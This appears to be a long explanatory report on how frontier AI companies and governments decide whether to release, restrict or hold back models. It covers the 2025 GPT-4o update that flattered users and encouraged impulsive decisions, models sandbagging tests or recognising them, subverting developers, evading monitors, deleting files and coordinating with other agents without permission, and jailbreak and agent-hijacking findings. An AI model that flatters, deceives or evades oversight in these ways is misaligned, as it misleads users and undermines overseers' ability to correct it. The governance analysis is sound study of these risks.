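Some companies have a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Decisions about a finished but unreleased model therefore depend largely on the voluntary policy. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document, which the blogger thezvi takes as a sign that companies will give regulators one account of their safety work and use another themselves.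 The separate documents could instead reflect the different scope of the laws, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell which promises a regulator can enforce.

### How precautionary classification works

Precautionary classification means treating a model as past a threshold because tests cannot rule it out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described High and Critical as two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. The tests are less clear, because no one can ethically test whether a novice with the model's help would make a biological weapon. Testers use substitutes such as questions about laboratory work, planning exercises and trials of harmless steps. A model that does badly on all of them is probably below the threshold. A model that does well on most of them has much of the knowledge a novice would need, but testers still don't know whether the novice would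 succeed.

When tests are inconclusive, the company asks whether it can still show that the model has not crossed the threshold, rather than trying to establish that it has. If it can't, it applies the safeguards for the higher level and tests those instead. The release then no longer depends on settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 standard, with filters that blocked dangerous answers on weapons and tighter security against theft of the weights. The company said that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It also checked that the model did not need ASL-4. A policy revision that took effect eight days before the release had made the ASL-3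 standard somewhat easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security had to withstand.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still classified the system as High capability in biology and released it with the corresponding safeguards.

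The third case was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level. Bloomberg Government had reported in December that OpenAI was already assuming new models could pose a High risk and was preparing layers of safeguards. OpenAI restricted part of the release by reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity uses for vetted customers and delaying access for outside developers who wanted to build the model into their own software.

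GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over what a High classification requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The text supports both readings. It lists protections against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of any model at the High level in cybersecurity, but the risk description beside that list refers to such a model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A company can therefore assign a model the higher level when it is unsure and still interpret that level's requirements narrowly.

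### Why it usually leads to release

The argument for precautionary classification is that a false alarm does little harm. In the previous section's invented example, a safe release is worth 100 and an unsafe one loses 1,000. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability that would make releasing it without protection unsafe. An unprotected release is then worth −340 on average. Safeguards that cost 5 and have a 95 per cent chance of working reduce the probability of an unsafe release to 2 per cent, which makes the release worth 73 on average, while holding the model back is worth nothing. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has wasted 5 on safeguards instead of losing 100 by never releasing it.

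This result depends on how likely the safeguards are to work. If the chance is only 70 per cent, the release is worth −37, and the company should hold back the model. The release breaks even at about 78 per cent. Precautionary classification is therefore a good answer to doubt about capability only if the evidence for the safeguards is strong.

Critics can object that companies rarely hold back a model under this practice. In all three cases the doubt led to release with more safeguards. The company that judges whether the safeguards are good enough also built them and wants to sell the model. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. The first High classification in an area may take months of preparation, but later ones take less work and are less likely to delay a release.

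The effect of precautionary classification depends on what the companies would otherwise have done. If they had needed proof that a model was dangerous before acting, they would probably have released all three models without the extra protection, so the classification made those releases safer. But it made the releases earlier if the companies would otherwise have waited until they understood the models better. Three cases are too few to tell which is true. Anthropic's 2025 policy could at least have led to a hold, because it did not allow the company to release Opus 4 until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

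Precautionary classification can halt development when no suitable safeguards exist. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model in development. Its framework required a halt until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model got this far, but eWeek reported that it was still preparing the new version. The company kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to collect "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Read strictly, "halt further development" would have covered the smaller runs too, though OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI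 was no more certain about Astra than it had been about GPT-5.3-Codex, but this time it stopped work because it lacked safeguards that it could apply at once.

### Why pass marks for alignment are harder to write

A capability threshold can refer to something familiar outside AI. OpenAI puts a model at the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People may disagree about whether a model meets these descriptions, but they can understand what the descriptions mean. Tests are likely to underestimate a model's abilities, because testers may fail to bring them out or the model may underperform on purpose. The company can correct for both by adding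 a margin.

Alignment tests can be wrong in either direction, as OpenAI's work on models that recognise tests showed, so a company does not know in which direction to allow for error. It also has to decide what to count. OpenAI says the tests for the GPT-6.2 models covered five kinds of failure: getting round restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions, coordinating with other agents without permission and breaking its rules for model behaviour. A new version might mislead users less often but delete more of their files. With a single pass mark, the company would have to weigh one failure against the other, and with separate pass marks it would have to set a tolerable rate for each.

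A strict pass mark would also require far more testing than the 300 clean runs discussed earlier. To be 95 per cent confident that a model oversteps in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, and each run may take an agent hours. OpenAI also warns that evidence that was enough to establish confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

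xAI's policy nevertheless set a numerical limit. A model could be deployed only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Anyone with the scores can check that rule, but it may be too lenient to justify a release, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of the cases would pass.

OpenAI's framework relies on arguments instead. A company can claim that a model will not cause severe harm because it has good values, follows instructions reliably, cannot act autonomously, would be caught by people and other AI systems, or has no access to anything it could damage. The last three claims do not depend on the model's intentions and are easier to test, but they become harder to defend as companies build agents that work alone for hours with access to a customer's systems. The failings of GPT-6.1 Astra are relevant to the claim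 about following instructions. The framework's standard for good values is "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception and similar behaviour, again without a number.

Anthropic's earlier policy also relied on argument, and it put the burden of proof on the developer. For models able to do much of the work of AI research, the company promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

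### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, apply this kind of argument before a model is finished, through the safety documents that OpenAI wants developers to produce for reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should check the training data both by hand and with AI agents, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. They should also attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find weaknesses, and store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

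Two of OpenAI's guidelines deal directly with doubtful evidence. Developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since this can make the tests unreliable, and stop the run if the rate passes a set limit. OpenAI did not specify the limit. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The guidelines as reported do not specify what should lead a reviewer to use the veto.

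OpenAI had already adopted a firmer rule for alerts in August. Help Net Security reported that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. This is "hold unless shown safe" with a time limit and a clear question to answer. Such a strict rule is practical for OpenAI because pausing one workload for an hour disrupts far less than postponing a product.

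The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release. A safety case holds only for its stated use, so a case for training cannot justify a release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers need to reconsider how they have adapted safety cases from other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers make such cases for both development and deployment. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so even a complete case needs a separate decision about how much risk to accept. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexities.

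### Reviews at each stage

In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI extended the approach to the rest of a model's development. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Throughout development, OpenAI relies on alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring.

The evidence that matters most changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation. It keeps training environments off the live internet, and a control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Isolation protects less once employees connect the model to the company's systems, so the review before internal use has to give more weight to alignment tests and live monitoring. Before release, the company also has to consider misuse and failures across a very large number of users.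 A model that is safe enough for one stage can therefore fail the review for the next, even if it hasn't changed.

OpenAI also said that the safety-case process would slow releases and that it would demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The company also left itself discretion over procedure, since its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group but do not have to be.

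Outside assessors could make these judgements easier to check. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Because each claim is narrow, evidence can count against it more easily than against a general claim that a model is aligned. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

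The assessors may not see enough to settle the claims. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. thezvi makes the more basic point that tests and audits have no force unless a bad result has consequences. The agreements let Apollo report that a claim has failed, but a report does not oblige OpenAI to hold back the model.

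Under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before crossing the first agreed capability threshold, A News reported. Monitoring is easier to test than alignment, because a developer can stage known misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch. The companies would still have to agree on how much the monitors must catch, and staged misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour.

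## Who decides, and what happens when the experts disagree

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a person or body, the release authority, decides whether to release or hold a model. The people who test the model do not make that decision, but their doubts reach the release authority through reviewers.

### From the tester to the release authority

Testers at OpenAI report to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its recommendations.

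At OpenAI, only the board can overrule leadership. In September 2024 the company turned the board's Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee gained the power, with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. Under a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

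The committee can use this power only if it hears about the doubt. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the first version of OpenAI's framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group sent its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee may demand more information but has to know what to ask for.

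The start of the chain has also been disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denied this, saying the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). It is also unclear how far up the chain the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra went, because the statement CBS News printed gave the company's reasons for holding the model back but did not name the body that decided.

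Anthropic has an official for these decisions, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its May 2025 policy, staff sent a report on their tests to this officer and the chief executive, who together decided whether the model was clearly below the next threshold and whether to release it. The officer's duties included approving releases, which amounts to a veto, but the policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

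Before releasing a model, Anthropic had to share the decision and the evidence for it with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company gave the trust the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could not stop a release themselves. They could only rely on the directors to stop it, or choose different directors later, when the model would probably already be in use.

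Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its policy named three that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which would prevail if they disagreed, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them.

### Five reviewers and four rules

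A committee also needs a way to turn several uncertain opinions into one decision. Suppose five reviewers examine a model that has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Each would independently object to 60 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. As in the earlier example, a safe release is worth 100, an unsafe one loses 1,000, and holding the model back is worth 0.

| The company holds the model if | Unsafe models released (false passes) | Safe models held (false alarms) | Average value |
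|---|---|---|---|
| The one reviewer who decides objects | 40% | 10% | 65.5 |
| A majority objects | 31.7% | 0.9% | 78.3 |
| The average estimate of the risk is above 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 82.9 |
| Anyone objects | 1.0% | 41.0% | 55.6 |

The third rule averages the reviewers' estimates instead of counting their votes. A reviewer who finds grounds for objecting should raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 5 to 24 per cent, and one who finds none should lower it to about 2.3 per cent. If one reviewer objects, the average is 6.6 per cent, which is below the release threshold of 9.1 per cent. If two object, it is 11 per cent. In this example, the company therefore holds the model whenever at least two reviewers object.

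Majority voting does worse because three experts can outvote the two who noticed a warning sign. Giving every expert a veto catches nearly all the unsafe models but also stops about 40% of the safe ones. Individual vetoes would do better than requiring two objections only if an unsafe release lost more than about 8,100, or 81 times the value of a safe one. That ratio is plausible for a product that could help cause a catastrophe.

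Averaging can badly understate the danger when the reviewers agree. If all five object, the average is only 24 per cent, although five independent warnings together imply a probability above 99 per cent. Even if a company would hold the model back at either probability, relying on the average might lead it to choose the wrong remedy, such as a restricted release for a model it should have cancelled.

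These results assume the reviewers can make different mistakes. If they all read the same test report and react the same way, five reviewers are no better than one, and every rule in the table produces 40 per cent false passes and 10 per cent false alarms. Adding a reviewer with a separate source of evidence can help more than changing the voting rule.

A veto may also lead reviewers to object only when they are nearly certain, because they know that one objection will stop a launch. If each reviewer then objected to 30 per cent of unsafe models and 2 per cent of safe ones, the veto rule would let through 17 per cent of the unsafe models and stop about 10 per cent of the safe ones.

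OpenAI and Anthropic leave releases to one or two accountable people who take advice. A good decider can give more weight to a panel's only biologist on a question about biology, and everyone knows whom to blame for a mistake. But the result depends on how much opposition the decider requires before holding a model back. A chief executive who released the model unless at least four of the five reviewers objected would let through 66 per cent of unsafe models, more than a single reviewer would. OpenAI's September guidelines, by contrast, give several senior managers a veto each, but only over training runs, where a false alarm is usually less disruptive.

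### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which its testers' judgment conflicted with its measurements. The case concerned an update to the personality of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024, after safety testing that some employees considered rushed, and had since updated its personality several times. It began rolling out the new update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

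The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April. In it, the company said its focus on short-term feedback had led the model to give supportive but insincere answers. This explained what had gone wrong in training but not why nobody had stopped the update.

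The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May and described the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the update did well on the standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, and those who tried it seemed to like it.

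Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that pointed to the update's fault, which was sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so passing them provided almost no evidence about it. The A/B test was misleading on this point, because people tend to like being flattered and a sycophantic model could do well for that reason. Giving each source of evidence equal weight would have made release look reasonable, since the update had passed the tests and users preferred it.

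OpenAI asked whether subjective impressions were enough to justify withholding the update. This put the burden of proof on the people with doubts, as managers had done to the engineers in the teleconference before the Challenger launch. OpenAI could instead have asked what the testers had noticed that the measurements might have missed. A few more days of conversations with the model might have answered this, and the delay would have done little harm because users already had a working version of ChatGPT.

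OpenAI's choice had some justification, because testers often find a new version slightly odd, and a company that stopped every update for that reason would rarely improve its product. OpenAI could also reverse this update quickly, though it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. But OpenAI itself concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers, and it planned an extra testing phase for volunteers. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later was consistent with that promise, because the reasons Jain gave were about the model's behaviour and the model had improved in other respects.

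### The Deployment Safety Board

A safety review can't protect users if a product can be released without it. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to examine new models for major risks before release. Kevin Roose's June 2024 New York Times article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reports former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Kokotajlo said that in late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

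Kokotajlo said he had heard from colleagues that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test. By their account, the board found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account and confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

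OpenAI's directors were also slow to learn of the missed approval. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. She also reported that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found approval for only one of them.

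Microsoft's correction confirms that real users received results from the model before the review. It does not show that anyone meant to evade the board. Staff at a search company run small experiments all the time and may not have thought of this one as a release. A rule that requires approval for a "deployment" therefore has to state whether a test on a small share of users counts as one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

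Outside evaluators can make a doubt public if people inside the company do not act on it. Some evaluators had seen confidential material before companies promised closer access in 2026. METR (2026), for instance, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

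The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. The dispute is difficult because a detail such as how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk.

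Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need permission to publish.

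OpenAI's November 2026 agreements divide the work among four groups. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that only employees use. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish evidence from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

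thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, since none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to bargain for access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, is meant to cover how test results affect release decisions, which is the part of the process that outsiders have seen least of.

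Embedded evaluators cannot stop a release at either company, so their influence depends on what they publish, and they can publish only if the companies keep letting them in. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits because they found gaps in the data. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they also told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, so they would not have to consider this risk.

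### Government tests and legal powers

Government testers also depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the voluntary agreements under which the company gives access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents in an attack that worked about half the time. The findings improved the product, but much of the work was on a version that customers were already using. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent groups to test Astra before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The agencies could advise OpenAI but could not withhold approval.

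The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to act against a model but does not require approval before release. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, and if it finds serious grounds for concern about a risk across the EU, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since the Commission has to establish its concern first, it largely bears the burden of proof in a doubtful case.

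California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no official the power to block a release. OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, so the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce under that law. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later removed that prohibition by amendment, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027.

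States can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. He accused the company of misleading the public about its safety precautions and asked for an order to change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has encountered, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).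 An injunction could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, but a lawsuit filed four months after an incident is a slow way to decide whether an imminent release should go ahead.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

Several proposals would let the US government decide whether to hold back a model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that released a model without complying would face daily fines.

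In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. A government agency or licensed private organisations would first test the model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The power would apply only to those four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

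The essay leaves open what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. In one passage, Amodei wants the government to block models that fail to meet high safety standards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But his list of specific measures would let the government act if it determines that a model poses unacceptable risks, so a model that nobody fully understands could go on sale. His November proposal is somewhat closer to the first version. It would let regulators stop training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Regulators would need to show only that safeguards had fallen behind, not that the model was dangerous.

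Some critics doubt that Anthropic will support such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the one federal bill the company's lobbyists had backed would have let the government block models only over imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval itself. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators could end up officially endorsing risky development. That objection is strongest if regulators approve models whenever the evidence is unclear. They could avoid it by holding those models back, but would then stop some safe ones too.

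Any of these bills would also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats had at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Donald Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that Congress would struggle to find the votes to override a veto unless it weakened the rules considerably.

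## Models that were held back, restricted or cancelled

AI companies held back language models before any of them had a written safety policy. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which continued whatever text a user gave it, but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Its evidence was the model's sample text, which was far more fluent than that of earlier models, and it had no examples of such misuse.

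OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, outside researchers found that many readers thought the model's text was credible and that extremists could train it further to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already published. By then the hold was much less effective, because two Brown University graduates had published a comparable model of their own in August.

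The concern over GPT-2 now looks like a false alarm, but holding the model back cost OpenAI little money because it was not selling it. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi finds the fear funny in hindsight but reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what effects generating text on demand would have.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months, more than 50 outside experts looked for ways to get dangerous help from the model, and OpenAI trained it further on what they found. By OpenAI's own measurements, the released version was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests that its rules forbid. It is hard to say how much of this period was a release hold, because OpenAI had announced no release date and any finished product would have needed some of this work. Microsoft also used an early version of GPT-4 in its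 Bing tests in India before the release, so the model was not kept entirely inside OpenAI.

Anthropic says it held back its first Claude over a different doubt, that a release would speed up the whole field. It trained the model in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. No test result could have ended this hold, because the worry depended on what rivals already had. Anthropic began to offer Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, but only to users it approved. The general public first got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Anthropic published its account of the 2022 decision only as it began to sell the model.

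### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public.

The danger was that people would misuse Mythos Preview, which could find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) and turn them into working attacks with little human help. thezvi wrote that releasing it would have given anyone with a credit card a supply of such attacks on every major operating system and browser. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reprinted the scores behind the decision. On CyberGym, a test built on known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. It scored 100 per cent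 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so that test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

Given these results, few people would have doubted that the model could help attackers if it had no safeguards. It was harder to judge whether Anthropic could build safeguards good enough for general use, and it did not have them in April.

Anthropic chose a restricted release called Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to find and repair flaws in important software first, and supported the work with $100 million in usage credits. Wider access was to depend on how this went, but that criterion was loose because outsiders couldn't tell how much repair would be enough.

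Anthropic released the models generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks in place. By Amodei's count, the company had held them back for four months and had probably given up much of its several-month lead over rivals. Outsiders knew about only the last two months of the delay, because the first two passed before the announcement.

Part of the restriction continued after June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5, the same model without them, still posed too great a cyber risk for public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The months of delay therefore gave Anthropic time to build protections around the underlying model and its partners time to patch their software, without making the model itself safe.

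It is less clear how much the head start helped defenders. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so the limit on access failed at least once. Constantin reported that by October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about six months after the April announcement before a rival model came close, which is long enough to patch a browser, but many organisations take longer to update old systems.

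### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 then went offline soon after its launch. *What Really Needs a Pause*, by akmaier, reports that Anthropic said the US government had issued an export-control directive suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The model did not go offline because the company had doubts about its own safety tests. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, and governments more often apply them to goods such as weapons and advanced chips.

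The Center for AI Safety described a concern that could justify the government's export directive. Fable 5 differed mainly in its safeguards from the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. If users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, meaning trick it into ignoring those safeguards, they would have much of what Anthropic had meant to withhold. This may not have been the government's reasoning, and the directive does not by itself show that anyone had broken the safeguards.

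The week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Fable 5 could not have had a full 30-day review unless Anthropic had handed it over before the order was signed. Government testers who wanted more time may have had few options besides stopping a product already on sale. akmaier accepts that such models can help attackers but objects to treating them only as a danger, and the suspension did interrupt lawful uses as well as harmful ones. Anthropic later released new models in both lines, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

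### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model could take on more complex tasks without human help, so users would have had fewer chances to notice when it went wrong.

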